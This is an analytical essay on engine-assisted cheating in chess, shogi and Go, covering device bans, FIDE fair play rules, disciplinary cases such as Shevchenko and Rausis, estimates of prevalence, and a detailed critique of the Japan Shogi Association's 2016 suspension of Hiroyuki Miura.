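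A fuller test would use unfamiliar positions from the middle of a game, where a player has to weigh plans as well as calculate. Researchers would also need results from professionals who learned the game before strong engines existed. In shogi and Go such players are still active, but as they get older it becomes harder to separate the effects of their training from those of age.

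## The case for searching players and banning devices

For years most associations trusted professionals not to consult engines during games. Now officials take away players' phones and search their clothes, and organisers delay broadcasts so that a friend at home cannot help in time. These measures make a long day harder for honest players, so associations need good reasons for them.

### Playing on trust

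Until December 2016 a shogi professional could leave the board at almost any point in a game. Players only had to stay within their allotted thinking time, according to a news report reposted in the forum thread *Top shogi player cheating*.

Players had this freedom for practical reasons. With five or six hours a side, a game can last from morning until late at night, and each player spends about half of it waiting for the opponent. Some lie down, and others go for a walk or eat alone. A rule that keeps everybody near the board is hardest on older players and those with health problems.

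A search also tells professionals that their colleagues think they might cheat. Many shogi professionals have known each other since they were apprentices. A cheat in such a group risks a lifetime's income and friendships. Suppose that cheating in one event would bring a gain G if nobody noticed and a loss L if somebody did, and that q is the chance of getting caught. Cheating does not pay if

q > G / (G + L).

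The best defence of the honour system is that established professionals have so much to lose that even light supervision may be enough. A professional who could gain 1 million yen by cheating, but would lose a career worth 99 million if caught, should be deterred by any risk of detection above 1%. For an amateur with the same gain and only 1 million yen to lose, the risk would need to be above 50%.

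Some amateur organisers still rely largely on trust. FESA's *Shogi official playing rules* (2017), which apply to European tournaments, forbid engines during play but require players only to silence their phones. Players may record their moves on a phone if the opponent does not object.

However, the calculation depends on players believing there is some risk. Once a phone could outplay a professional, a player could get help unseen during a minute in a toilet cubicle. ChessTech's *Trust was yesterday* quotes a further argument, that without controls players "will assume that others are cheating and start to cheat themselves". A player who believes that rivals are getting help expects to lose prize money by staying honest, so even mistaken suspicion can lead to cheating.

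Sponsors may also leave a game that looks easy to corrupt. FIDE and the Association of Chess Professionals set up a joint committee on cheating in 2013. Its proposals, FIDE's *Annex 34*, acknowledged that only a limited number of cases were well established, but warned that "no one wants to be associated with" a sport in which computer help can easily change results.

Searches can also protect innocent players. Let p be the chance that a player has a device, and s the chance that a search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

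p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

If p is 10% and s is 90%, the result is about 1%. A player who comes under suspicion after a game can cite the search in their defence, whereas the honour system gives them nothing to cite. But this defence works only if officials also checked the building, because a player with empty pockets may have hidden a phone there earlier.

### The shogi association's lockers

On 5 October 2016 the Japan Shogi Association announced that it would ban phones and other electronic devices during official games from 14 December. According to the BBC's *Japan shogi players face smartphone ban*, which relied on the Asahi newspaper, players would have to leave their phones in lockers and could not go out during a game. The association would expel anyone caught breaking the rules. Until 14 December, players would pass through metal detectors.

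The Washington Times (2016) gave a slightly different account, in which players could not leave the tournament room and the metal detectors were part of the new system rather than a stopgap. It cited the BBC, whose version is more plausible because players need access to a toilet during ten hours of play. As far as is publicly known, professionals must still hand in their devices, stay in the building and have their meals brought to them.

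The association needs both the lockers and the ban on going out. If players could go out, they could use a second phone or get help from a friend, and the lockers would achieve little. If they stayed in but kept their phones, they could consult an engine in the toilet. Neither rule stops someone inside the building from passing on a move. Colleagues and reporters often analyse the day's games there with engines, so the association still depends on trust to prevent this.

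Expulsion is a severe penalty for a breach that could be as minor as a forgotten phone. Directors may hesitate to end a career over that, and players who expect this will take the threat less seriously. A scale of penalties, starting with the loss of the game, would be easier to apply consistently.

The ten weeks' notice gave the association time to prepare. But within days of the announcement, before the new rules took effect, it suspended Hiroyuki Miura over games played under the old ones, when players could leave the board and nobody searched them.

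### Searches and scanners in chess

Chess acted earlier, with new Laws of Chess that took effect in July 2014. The Mary Sue's *Gamechanger* reported that a player who brought a phone into the venue now lost the game. The rule was hard on people who had come straight from work. FIDE's *Changes of the article 11.3.b.of the Laws of Chess*, put to its General Assembly later that year, let organisers permit a phone in a bag if it was completely switched off.

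FIDE's *Article 11*, on the conduct of players, keeps that compromise. If it is evident that a player has an unauthorised device on their person, the player loses the game, unless the event's rules provide a milder penalty. The ban covers the whole venue, including toilets, refreshment rooms and smoking areas. Players may visit these places while the opponent is thinking, but they need the arbiter's permission to leave the playing area on their own turn, or to leave the venue at any time.

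An arbiter can inspect a player's clothes, bags and body. The inspection must be private, and the inspector must be of the same gender as the player.

FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024), in force since 18 November 2024, set three levels of protection.

| Level | Events include | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | World championships, major continental events, prize funds above €100,000 | A separate anti-cheating team, secure storage for devices, random and post-game checks |
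| Increased | National championships, events where players can qualify for titles, prize funds of €15,000 or more | An anti-cheating specialist, with storage and random checks recommended |
| Standard | Other rated events | A responsible person, who may also be an arbiter, and at least one type of detection equipment |

FIDE's own top events should have one specialist for every 50 players. An event with 1,000 players should have ten specialists and ten local volunteers. Few organisers could afford this, and FIDE at first made the measures compulsory only for its world events and events it helps to fund. Its president can lower the level by one step in exceptional circumstances. Most rated tournaments can therefore choose how much of the system to adopt.

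Search equipment has become more elaborate. FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Protection Measures* (2018) stated that a hand-held metal detector would be enough in most cases. The 2024 list adds thermal cameras, Bluetooth scanners and non-linear scanners, which respond to the semiconductors in a device even when it is switched off. The European Chess Union's *European Anti-cheating rules* also bar players from using their own pens and watches, and provide for random checks during games.

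*FIDE World Cup 2025* (Nair, 2025) describes the security measures in Goa. A team of nine searched the hall nearly two hours before play, scanned players as they entered and counted their visits to the toilet. Spectators could bring phones only during the first visiting slot of the day. M. S. Gopakumar, who led the team, still considered observation the most important method. He had caught cheats at Indian tournaments after noticing that their posture at the board looked unnatural. Posture is a reasonable cue for a closer search but would be poor evidence on its own, because nervous or ill people also sit oddly.

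World championship players face the tightest supervision. For the match between Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov that began in Geneva in November 2026, FIDE (2026) required both players to arrive at least ten minutes early for a security check. The chief arbiter had to be able to see their rest area, and an arbiter had to accompany any player who left the venue. A player who broke these rules could be fined up to $10,000, a small sum beside the $2.5 million prize fund, but cheating itself carried much heavier penalties.

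Searches of ordinary players are fairly quick. Officials at the 2025 world amateur championship scanned everyone before every round, and Serbia Chess' *Fair Play Measures World Amateur 2025* (2025) told players that a scan usually took no more than 30 seconds. At that rate, scanning 200 players would take up to 100 minutes with one scanner, or 25 with four. The delay is tolerable at a championship but would be a burden at a weekend event with three rounds a day.

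### What a broadcast delay prevents

The World Cup and the amateur championship broadcast their games 15 minutes late, and the European rules require the same delay. This is meant to hinder help from outside the hall, since an accomplice has to see the position, get a move from an engine and send it to the player before the player moves.

In Geneva each player has 120 minutes for the first 40 moves, an average of three minutes a move. One move by each player therefore takes about six minutes, so a 15-minute delay puts an accomplice who relies on the broadcast two or three moves behind, which is usually too late for the advice to be useful.

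A broadcast delay gives less protection in critical positions, because players often think for 20 or 30 minutes there and the broadcast has time to catch up. It also doesn't stop a player from using their own phone or getting help from an accomplice in the hall, which is why officials control spectators' devices as well. Still, there is little reason not to use a delay, since it doesn't burden honest players and barely inconveniences the audience.

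### When a player refuses a search

A search rule needs a penalty for players who refuse. At the 2016 Olympiad, a player who refused an inspection would forfeit, according to Chess Daily News' *42nd World Chess Olympiad*. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) treat refusal as a rule violation separate from cheating.

Treating refusal as a separate offence from cheating protects people who object to a search for reasons of dignity or health, but it can also give a cheat a lighter penalty for refusing a search than for being caught. FIDE's ethics commission banned one player, Stefan Dox, for a year for refusing a scan. Grandmasters it convicted of using a phone or similar device were banned for three years or more and lost their titles.

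Anti-doping rules deal with this problem by punishing a refused test about as heavily as a positive one. FIDE could do the same if it also let players disclose medical devices in advance and request a different kind of inspection. Without these safeguards, a heavier penalty would mostly put pressure on honest players who have a medical device or another good reason to object to the usual inspection.

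### From the arbiter to the ethics commission

An arbiter can end a game immediately but cannot ban a player from chess. A case must pass through several stages before a player can receive a longer penalty.

Anyone with a FIDE identity number can complain in writing on a set form. During a tournament, the complaint goes to the chief fair play officer, or to the chief arbiter if there is none. That official investigates and sends a report to FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which can also open a case on its own initiative. A complaint based only on someone playing better than their rating suggests counts as unfounded.

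The commission can appoint a panel of up to three members to examine the physical evidence, witnesses' observations and any statistical analysis of the moves. If the panel unanimously finds the evidence too weak, it dismisses the case. Otherwise it writes a report and proposes a penalty, and the commission decides by majority vote whether to refer the case to the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission. The accused must have had a chance to respond in writing. Everyone involved must keep the investigation confidential until it ends.

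National federations deal with most cases from small events, but their penalties apply only in their own countries unless FIDE adopts them. Cases that involve players with master or grandmaster titles go to FIDE whatever the size of the event. Cases must be brought within five years, or within one year for online events.

The ethics commission can ban a player for between one month and 15 years, or for life in exceptional cases. It borrowed its standard of proof, "comfortable satisfaction", from sports arbitration. The standard is lower than absolute proof, and circumstantial evidence can meet it. A player who loses the case has 21 days to go to the appeal chamber and another 21 days after its ruling to go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

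This is slow, but the Fair Play Commission can ask for a provisional suspension in the meantime. In Kirill Shevchenko's case it made the request on 17 October 2024, four days after the game in question, and the ethics commission agreed the next day. The first ruling took another five months and the appeal another five after that. The player therefore suffers much of the harm from the delay, which would be a serious injustice if he turned out to be innocent.

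### Cameras and faces online

Organisers cannot search a player's home, so online events rely on cameras, microphones and shared screens. Under FIDE's regulations, a player who switches one off can be penalised but is not presumed to have cheated for that alone, which is sensible because connections fail for innocent reasons. If statistical evidence is not enough, FIDE can still use video, expert opinion and other circumstances to treat a player as having cheated.

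A camera shows only part of a room, and a shared screen shows only one device. Organisers can ask for a second camera angle, but each addition intrudes further into players' homes and requires more equipment, which poorer players may not have. FIDE also has jurisdiction only over its own online competitions, although it may monitor private ones with prize money or top players. The large platforms police everyday games under their own terms.

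In a candidates' debate on 9 September 2026, Timur Turlov, who was running for president of FIDE, proposed using facial recognition to identify online players. World Chess' *Turlov Wants Facial Recognition And AI In FIDE War On Chess Cheating* reported his remarks. Turlov, who runs a financial company, compared the idea to opening a bank account in Kazakhstan with a photograph and official identification. FIDE would compare each professional player with a picture it already held. For everyone else, the aim would be to stop one person from having several competitive accounts. He also wanted FIDE to invest in an AI system to detect cheating, but accepted that nothing would eliminate cheating entirely.

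The delegates elected Turlov on 26 September. The summary in ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026) includes plans for a Chess960 rating system but no rule on facial recognition, which therefore remains a proposal.

Facial recognition would make it harder to impersonate another player or to return under a new name after a ban, but it would not show whether a correctly identified player was using an engine. World Chess, which runs FIDE's official online platform, also raised questions about privacy, data storage and how such a system would work across all the national federations. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, having announced a similar service in 2025 that checks identities and registers players with FIDE within seconds (Vox Markets, *World Chess rolls out instant FIDE ID verification*).

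Turlov's two uses also differ in difficulty. Checking that a professional matches one stored picture takes a single comparison. To find duplicate accounts, FIDE would have to compare each new face with every face on file. If a system wrongly matches two strangers with probability f, and there are N faces on file, a new player's chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If f is one in a million and N is 500,000, the result is about 39%. FIDE would need either a much more accurate system or both staff to review the matches and a quick way for honest players to clear themselves. Turlov called face recognition "the simplest solution", but this is true only of the first use.

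### Three Go associations

The Chinese Weiqi Association announced a phone ban in November 2017, six months after Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo. American Go E-Journal's *Chinese go authorities ban phones at matches* (2017) reported that players could not carry or look at an electronic device during a match, and that anyone found with one would lose immediately. Players also could not return to their hotel rooms during a break unless they had special needs and a referee went with them. Without this rule, a player could spend the whole break studying the position with an engine.

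Japan's Go association, the Nihon Ki-in, acted later. The forum thread *New Nihon Ki-in rules* (2020) discussed the association's changes in December 2020. One contributor asked whether they were purely preventive, prompted by events in Korea and China. Another knew of no incidents or even rumours of cheating in Japanese professional Go. The Nihon Ki-in apparently acted before it had a scandal of its own, unlike the shogi association.

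One way to control breaks is to abolish them. The Nihon Ki-in held its autumn 2024 entrance examination at its Nagoya branch without a lunch break. Six candidates competed for one professional place, with two hours each on the clock. They had to eat in a designated place, using their own thinking time. The notice gives no reason for this, but it removes the period in which a candidate could study the position unobserved.

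South Korea had the most direct experience of cheating with engines. In January 2020 officials caught a candidate in a professional qualifying tournament using concealed equipment to receive an engine's moves from an accomplice. A court sentenced the candidate to a year in prison. Later in 2020 the Korea Baduk Association punished one of its professionals, Kim Eun-ji, over an online game.

The Chinese rule focused on devices and hotel rooms, the Japanese examination focused on breaks, and the Korean cases involved both qualifying events and online play. During the pandemic, the associations held international matches online, with the players in supervised rooms in their own countries. The arrangement lost much of the convenience of online play, but officials could watch the players almost as closely as at an ordinary tournament.

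### How the proven cheats were caught

Shevchenko's case is the best documented. He was 22 and among the world's top 100 players when he won his first two games at the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024. According to ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case* (2025), both opponents complained about his behaviour. Francisco Vallejo, who lost to him in the second round, noticed that Shevchenko kept spending long periods in the same toilet cubicle, returning to play several quick moves and then leaving again.

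A search of the toilets turned up a phone with a handwritten request not to touch it. The organisers expelled Shevchenko and awarded both games to his opponents. His club objected that nobody had conclusively proved the phone was his, and he denied wrongdoing at first. On 18 October he admitted in an email to the ethics commission that he had used a phone during the game against Vallejo. He later said that he had opened the Lichess app in the toilet several times and had stopped leaving the board around move 30.

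The first chamber treated this as an attempt to cheat, banned him for three years with one year suspended, and let him keep his grandmaster title. On appeal, Shevchenko asked for a ban of at most 12 months, while the Fair Play Commission wanted his title revoked.

The FIDE Ethics and Disciplinary Commission's appeal ruling of August 2025, *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship*, dealt mainly with the difference between cheating and attempting to cheat. The chamber held that FIDE's code treats the two alike and that the confession had settled the matter anyway. The Fair Play Commission's practical reason for the rule was that players caught with a device tend to say they did not use it, which is hard to disprove. The chamber also refused to treat Shevchenko more leniently for using a clumsy method, since that would favour cheats who plan badly.

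Shevchenko's better argument was that his punishment should be consistent with earlier cases. Two earlier offenders had received two-year bans without admitting anything, and a third, who had analysed a game with software on his phone, had received one year. The chamber replied that grandmasters should meet a higher standard because they enjoy invitations, fees and sponsorship, and because the public sees them as ambassadors for chess. It found closer precedents in the cases of two other grandmasters, Gaioz Nigalidze and Igors Rausis. Both had lost their titles, and the chamber revoked Shevchenko's as well.

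The chamber gave no weight to a second phone mentioned in news reports and the original complaint, because nobody had submitted evidence of it. The Fair Play Commission conceded that a statistical analysis of Shevchenko's moves could not have been used to convict him. According to FIDE (2025), the active part of the ban ended on 18 October 2026, and the suspended year runs until 18 October 2027.

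Rausis's offence lasted longer. His rating had climbed to almost 2,700 by the time he was 58, an age when most players are in decline, and some colleagues had become suspicious. According to Oxera's *Computer move?*, he was accused at an open tournament in Strasbourg in 2019, where a photograph showed him with a phone in a toilet cubicle. He confessed to several violations. Despite his confession and poor health, the ethics commission revoked his title and banned him for six years, twice as long as Nigalidze.

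Shogi's clearest case arose at the Student Meijin tournament in Tokyo, which the shogi association supports and whose winner qualifies for a professional event. A student won it on 4 June 2023, but other participants complained that he had left the board too often. NHK (2023) reported that the student federation then questioned him and found that his phone had been switched on and that he had used a shogi app in the semi-final and final. The rules required players to switch off their phones, but apparently not to hand them in. The federation told NHK that it had believed in trusting the participants.

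The two Go cases led to different penalties. Kim was 13 when she used an engine in an online game against the 9-dan Lee Yeong-gu in September 2020. She admitted it, and the Korean association suspended her for a year. In 2025 the Chinese association revoked the professional rank of Qin Siyue, a 2-dan, and banned her for eight years for using an engine on a hidden phone during a national championship game.

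| Player | Main evidence | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rausis, chess, 2019 | Photograph and confession | Six-year ban, title revoked | None known |
| Kim, Go, 2020 | Confession | One-year suspension | None known |
| Student champion, shogi, 2023 | Federation's inquiry, phone switched on | Disqualification, runner-up declared champion | None reported |
| Shevchenko, chess, 2024 | Phone, note and confession | Three-year ban with one year suspended, title revoked on appeal | His failed, the prosecutors' succeeded |
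| Qin, Go, 2025 | Hidden phone | Eight-year ban, rank revoked | None known |

Kim's age and confession can justify a lighter penalty than Qin's, though perhaps not one only one-eighth as long. Neither association has to follow the other's precedents.

In the chess and shogi cases, people noticed suspicious behaviour before anybody found a device. Shevchenko and the student drew suspicion because they were frequently absent. No entrance scanner is known to have caught any of the five players. This supports Gopakumar's emphasis on observation and suggests that inspecting toilets during play may be more useful than buying a better entrance scanner.

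The known cases don't show that entrance scans are useless, because a player who leaves a phone at the hotel to avoid a scanner never becomes a case. Scans may also have pushed cheats into hiding devices in the building, where other people can find them. The student's case is the nearest thing to a test of play without such controls, and he kept a working phone through two rounds of a national championship.

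These cases make the risk to a player's career seem a weaker deterrent. Shevchenko had years of professional chess ahead of him and still took the risk, presumably because he thought he was very unlikely to be caught. Penalties matter less to someone who does not expect to face them, so an association choosing between longer bans and more officials should probably hire more officials.

### How common is cheating?

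Nobody can work out the amount of cheating from the number of convictions. If N players compete, a share c of them cheat and officials prove a share d of the cases, the expected number of proven cheats is

N × c × d.

Ten proven cheats among 10,000 players could mean that 0.1% cheat and officials catch them all, or that 2% cheat and officials catch one in twenty. A rise in convictions could come from more cheating or from better detection. Detected cases are also unlikely to be typical, because a player who looks at a phone once in a tournament attracts less attention than one who disappears every few moves.

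Officials have differed more in tone than in substance. In an address on cheating during the online boom, FIDE's then president called computer help "a real plague" but described the number of suspicious cases as "fairly low". An official at a private tournament in Paris in 2025 told Firstpost that organisers "can never guarantee 100% detection", even with airport-style scanners and signal detectors.

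FIDE's regulations contain an indirect estimate. They presume cheating if a player's z-score, the number of standard deviations above what is expected of an honest player with that rating, exceeds 4.25 online or 5.00 over the board. An honest player would exceed the online threshold about once in 93,000 tests. Given the "observed rate" of online cheating, FIDE puts the odds that such a player has cheated at about 1,000 to 1. If every cheat would exceed the threshold, the prior odds of cheating must be roughly

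1,000 / 93,000,

or about 1%. The same calculation for over-the-board play, where an honest player would exceed the threshold once in almost 3.5 million tests, gives about one in 3,500.

These are working assumptions, not counts, and the second is especially rough because FIDE says only that the over-the-board threshold is "similarly placed". If only half of all cheats would exceed the thresholds, both implied rates would double. The gap between the two rates is still plausible, because a player at home faces no search and usually no arbiter.

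Platforms have more data on cheating than anyone else. In its 2022 report on the grandmaster Hans Niemann, Chess.com estimated that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat. That is well below the 1% implied by FIDE's online threshold, but Chess.com's figure covers a huge number of casual users, many of whom play rarely and with nothing at stake, while FIDE is concerned with competitions. A platform also counts only the accounts that its own methods identify, so it probably misses careful cheats, and it has a commercial reason to reassure its customers. Counts of closed accounts can overstate the number of people who cheat, because one person can open several accounts.

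Surveys can reach cheats whom nobody has caught, provided that they answer honestly. One technique gives them cover. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No individual "yes" reveals anything, but if a share λ of all answers is "yes", the estimated share of cheats is

2λ − 1.

If 520 of 1,000 players answer "yes", the estimate is 4%, but the coin tosses add so much noise that the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Researchers would need around 40,000 respondents to reduce it to one point. That is possible on a large online platform but not among shogi professionals, because there are fewer than two hundred of them. The question also has to be precise. Both a child who tried an engine once and a professional who cheats for prize money would truthfully answer "yes" to "Have you ever used an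 engine in a game?"

Random searches could give a better estimate of how many players carry devices in over-the-board chess, and FIDE already requires its chief fair play officers at top events to keep a record of scans. If officials search n randomly chosen players and find no devices, they can be about 95% confident that the share of players carrying a detectable device is below 3/n. After 3,000 clean searches, that limit is 0.1%. FIDE could publish the number of random searches and devices found at each level of event. The results would not cover phones hidden in the building or help from another person, and they would reflect how players behave when they know they might be searched.

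## Suspension on suspicion in the Miura case of 2016

On 12 October 2016 the Japan Shogi Association suspended Hiroyuki Miura, a 9-dan, until the end of the year. He was due to start a match three days later for the Ryūō, the title with the largest prize in shogi. Several colleagues suspected him of secretly using an engine, but nobody had caught him doing so. An independent panel cleared him in December, after another player had taken his place and the match had ended.

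Miura was 42 and had been a professional since 1992. He was best known for winning the Kisei title in 1996 from Yoshiharu Habu, who then held all seven major titles. In early September 2016 he beat Tadahisa Maruyama two games to one for the right to challenge Akira Watanabe for the Ryūō title. He had never reached the Ryūō title match before.

He also stood to earn a great deal from it. The loser of a Ryūō title match now receives 16.5 million yen, and the challenger gets another 7 million, so Miura could have expected about 23.5 million even if he lost every game. The amounts were slightly lower in 2016, but he earned only about 20 million from all his tournaments that year. The winner's prize is 44 million, so if his chance of winning the match was q, his expected income from it at today's rates was

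23.5 + 27.5q million yen,

or 34.5 million at q = 40%.

### From rumour to suspension

Murase and Fukamatsu (2016) reported in the Asahi newspaper that Miura had stood out since the summer for how often he left the room during games. Some professionals had also noticed that his moves often matched those suggested by a shogi app. According to The Japan Times, they thought he might be using his phone to reach a program on a computer elsewhere.

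On 5 October the association announced its ban on phones, which would take effect in December. On 10 October Watanabe met six other leading players in private to discuss Miura, who was not invited. They included Kōji Tanigawa, the association's president, Akira Shima, one of its directors, and Shōta Chida, a 5-dan known for his expertise with engines. The players looked at data suggesting that Miura's moves regularly matched an engine's. After the meeting Watanabe decided not to play an opponent suspected of cheating, although he knew he might lose his title by refusing.

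The directors questioned Miura the next day, with Watanabe present. Miura denied cheating and said he had left the board to rest in another room. According to the association, he also offered to miss the title match because he would not play while others questioned his integrity. He gave Murase and Fukamatsu much the same reason, saying he "cannot play a game while people are having doubts about me".

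A player who wanted to withdraw had to give the association written notice by 12 October, and Miura did not. The association suspended him from all official games until 31 December and made Maruyama the challenger. Miura then issued a statement through a lawyer, denying that he had ever used an engine during a game and objecting to the penalty. The title match between Watanabe and Maruyama, whom Miura had beaten to qualify, began on 15 October.

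### The evidence and Miura's answers

Opponents could easily notice Miura's absences, but the absences were hard to interpret. All professionals were then free to leave the board, so a count of his absences would have meant little without counts for other players and for Miura in earlier years. The timing would have been more informative, because repeatedly leaving in difficult positions and playing a strong move soon after returning is more suspicious than taking a long rest on the opponent's turn. Miura's explanation was plausible, and it could be partly checked because other people use the rest rooms and corridors of the association's building.

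The match rates were also hard to interpret. Miura was one of the strongest players in Japan and, like his colleagues, could study with engines at home, so he would often choose an engine's move without help. Players who calculated match rates only for games they already found suspicious would also tend to find high ones. The association needed figures for all of Miura's recent games and for comparable games by his rivals.

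His colleagues' impressions deserved some weight, since top professionals can sometimes recognise a move that a person would be unlikely to find. But these impressions were not independent of the other evidence, because a player who has heard that a rival may be cheating is more likely to find his absences suspicious and to attribute his good moves to an engine. Nor do seven people who have discussed their doubts together provide seven separate pieces of evidence. Maruyama, who had just lost the qualifying match to Miura and stood to gain most from his removal, said that he had noticed nothing suspicious during their games.

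Miura responded that he had shown the association images of all the software on his computer and phone, but that it "did not scrutinize any of these documents" before punishing him. The images could not have proved his innocence, because a player can delete an app, own a second phone, or reach an engine through a remote connection without having a shogi program on the phone. The devices themselves were more useful, since a specialist can search them for deleted programs and records of past connections. An examination would have cost little and might have uncovered strong evidence against him. It was also urgent, because people who keep using a phone or computer can unintentionally overwrite old data.

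### What the panel found

The association announced an independent panel on 27 October, fifteen days after it suspended Miura. The panel consisted of three lawyers, led by Keiichi Tadaki, a former prosecutor-general of Japan. They had to decide whether Miura had cheated and whether the association had responded properly.

The panel concentrated on four of Miura's wins. He had beaten Toshiaki Kubo on 26 July, Maruyama in the last two games of their qualifying match, and Watanabe in a league game on 3 October, a week before the private meeting. The panel interviewed those involved, had specialists examine Miura's devices, and studied video recordings and how often moves matched an engine's choices.

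The panel announced its conclusions on 26 December. It had found no sign of cheating on the devices. The most specific allegation about Miura's absences was that he had been away for about half an hour during the game against Kubo, but the video showed that he had not. The panel also rejected the broader claim that he had left the board excessively. It found that other professionals had games with comparable match rates and that repeated analysis of one game could produce different figures, so the match rates did not establish that he had cheated.

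The video is the strongest of these findings because it directly contradicted an allegation. The specialists who examined the devices found nothing, but they could check only the equipment they were given. A normal match rate is what one would expect from an honest player, but it does not rule out one or two consultations. No inquiry could have proved that Miura never received help, but the association had to justify suspending him, and the panel's work left it with no grounds for doing so.

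The panel nevertheless judged the suspension appropriate in the circumstances, because it thought the association had no real alternative. Miura disagreed, and at his own press conference he asked why the association had kept him out of the title match when there was no evidence of wrongdoing.

### Apologies, dismissals and a settlement

Tanigawa apologised to Miura the day after the panel reported. According to The Japan Times, he announced that Miura could play again in January and that he and two other executives would take pay cuts of about 30% for three months. The reinstatement gave Miura very little, since his suspension would have expired on 31 December anyway. Watanabe had already retained his title by beating Maruyama 4–3.

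Tanigawa resigned as president on 18 January 2017. The Japan Times reported that he admitted "a flaw" in how the association had handled the suspicion. Shima, the director in charge of the matter, resigned too. On 6 February the association named another leading player, Yasumitsu Satō, to serve the rest of Tanigawa's term.

After the resignations, 28 current and former professionals petitioned for the removal of five other board members, and on 27 February the association held an emergency meeting by video link between Tokyo and Osaka. Of the 234 members entitled to vote, 216 did so, 64 of them by proxy. They dismissed Teruichi Aono, Daisuke Nakagawa and Daisuke Katagami but kept the other two. Because the association consists of its players, Miura's rivals had been able to investigate him, but ordinary members were also able to remove the directors responsible within five months.

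Miura returned to play on 13 February, losing to Habu in the next year's Ryūō tournament. The association protected his place in the top league, although he had missed games there during the suspension. On 24 May Miura met Watanabe and accepted his apology. Later that day, Miura and Satō announced a settlement. Both sides accepted the panel's findings, and the association agreed to compensate Miura for lost fees, distress and damage to his reputation. They did not disclose the amount, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered even what he would have earned by losing the title match.

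Money could replace the fees Miura lost, but not the Ryūō title match he had qualified for at 42 and missed because of the suspension. In August 2018 he won his 600th official game, against Nakagawa, one of the dismissed directors. He was still in the top class of the Ryūō tournament in the 2025–26 season, but has not reached another Ryūō title match.

### Why the directors hurried

The directors had good reasons not to ignore the suspicion. The players who raised it were among the best judges of shogi, and one was the reigning champion. Tanigawa had held the Ryūō title four times and Shima had been its first holder, so both understood title matches and how top professionals think. They also knew that a phone could give a player decisive help and that nobody had searched Miura during the summer's games.

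Waiting was risky because the match was due to begin on 15 October. If Miura had cheated against Maruyama, Maruyama was the rightful challenger. The association could restore his place before the match began, but doing so would have been difficult once Miura and Watanabe had played several games. If the directors had let the match begin and later found proof of cheating, they would have wronged Maruyama, and he could have said that they had known about the suspicion in time to act.

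The association also had to consider its sponsor, the Yomiuri newspaper. If Watanabe refused to play, the newspaper could lose its most important shogi event. If he played and the suspicion became public, readers might attribute every strong move by Miura to an engine, even if Miura had played honestly. The newspaper would then have paid for a championship whose result many people did not trust.

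Miura's offer to withdraw must have appealed to the directors, because it would let them replace him without deciding whether he was guilty and investigate later. When his written notice did not arrive by the deadline, they still needed a challenger for a match that would start in three days.

The panel accepted that the directors had no real choice, and its opinion matters because its members were outsiders with long legal experience. But this argument supports only a temporary decision about the match and does not explain why the association also suspended Miura from every other tournament for eleven weeks. He could have played in those tournaments without Watanabe's cooperation, and neither Maruyama's place nor the Yomiuri's title match depended on them.

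### Faults in the procedure

Miura's rivals acted as investigators. Watanabe, who was about to play Miura for the title and had recently lost to him, helped to assemble the case against him and then attended the questioning. There is no reason to think Watanabe was insincere, since he was prepared to risk his title. He also had little to gain from facing Maruyama instead, since he had beaten Maruyama 4–1 in both of their earlier Ryūō matches and Miura 3–0 in a title match in 2014. But a sincere accuser can still be wrong, and Watanabe had told the directors that he would not play if they rejected his view. As far as is known, nobody at the private meeting was responsible for looking for evidence in Miura's favour.

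Watanabe could have given evidence to people with no stake in the match. An accused player benefits from hearing the accuser, so Watanabe's presence at the questioning might have been fair if Miura had been able to prepare, challenge the evidence and bring an adviser. But the directors questioned Miura one day after his colleagues had excluded him from a meeting, and four days before the first game.

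The directors had no known standard of proof. They could have required direct evidence, a finding that cheating was more likely than not, or only enough suspicion to justify a temporary measure. These standards lead to different decisions on the same facts. If the directors thought there was a 30% chance that Miura had cheated, they might reasonably have ordered a search, but not punished him. Without a standard, they could go from deciding that they had to respond to the suspicion to barring him from play without noticing how much more evidence the second decision required.

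The Japan Shogi Association also had no written procedure for handling accusations against a professional, but it could have adapted one from that spring's match rules, which covered accusations against the side running the shogi program Ponanza.

The association suspended Miura first, then told reporters that it would ask a team of lawyers to continue the inquiry. Punishing a player before the investigation is finished encourages mistakes, because the directors then have a reason to hope that the lawyers will find something. The sequence also made the inquiry nearly useless for saving Miura's title match, which was under way by the time the association announced the panel.

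FIDE also acted within days in Kirill Shevchenko's case, but only after a search had found a phone, and a body separate from the investigators decided on his provisional suspension. The shogi directors suspended Miura without having found a device and without a neutral body to make the decision.

The association officially suspended Miura for failing to submit a notice of withdrawal on time, but the real reason was the suspicion that he had cheated. He had no reason to submit the notice if he had decided to play after all, and if he still intended to withdraw, an official could have resolved the missing form with a telephone call. When the association reinstated him in December, The Japan Times described the suspension simply as a response to his alleged use of an app.

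The length of the suspension fits neither reason. Eighty-one days is very long for a late form and oddly short for proven cheating, since the penalty for breaking the new device rules was expulsion. The suspension ran until 31 December and so kept Miura out of the whole title match, which suggests that the directors set its length to get the result they needed.

This mismatch made the penalty harder to contest. Even if Miura showed that he had not used an engine, he would still face the charge of failing to submit a form, and a good reason for not submitting it would not remove the suspicion of cheating. The association should have stated the allegation it was acting on, so that he knew what he had to answer.

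### What else the association could have done

The association could have let Miura play under supervision. It was already planning to use metal detectors before the phone ban began in December, and a title match is easier to control than an ordinary day of games because it has only two players. Officials could have searched both players, taken their devices and accompanied them when they left the board. Ryūō title games last two days, so officials would also have needed to keep phones and computers out of the players' hotel rooms overnight.

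Supervision would have protected the title match, and applying the same rules to both players would have avoided singling Miura out. It would not have settled whether Miura had cheated against Maruyama, and it would have worked only if Watanabe played. The directors could have told Watanabe that he was free to give evidence but would lose the match if he refused to play. That would have been hard on a champion with honest doubts, but he would have borne the consequences of his own decision, which instead fell on Miura.

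The directors could have dealt with both problems by delaying the first game, securing Miura's devices at once, and keeping both his place and Maruyama's claim open until an outside panel reported. The actual panel took 60 days. At that speed, a panel appointed on 12 October would have reported on about 11 December, and the match could have started in the new year. Examining only the devices and the video of the disputed absence might have taken much less time.

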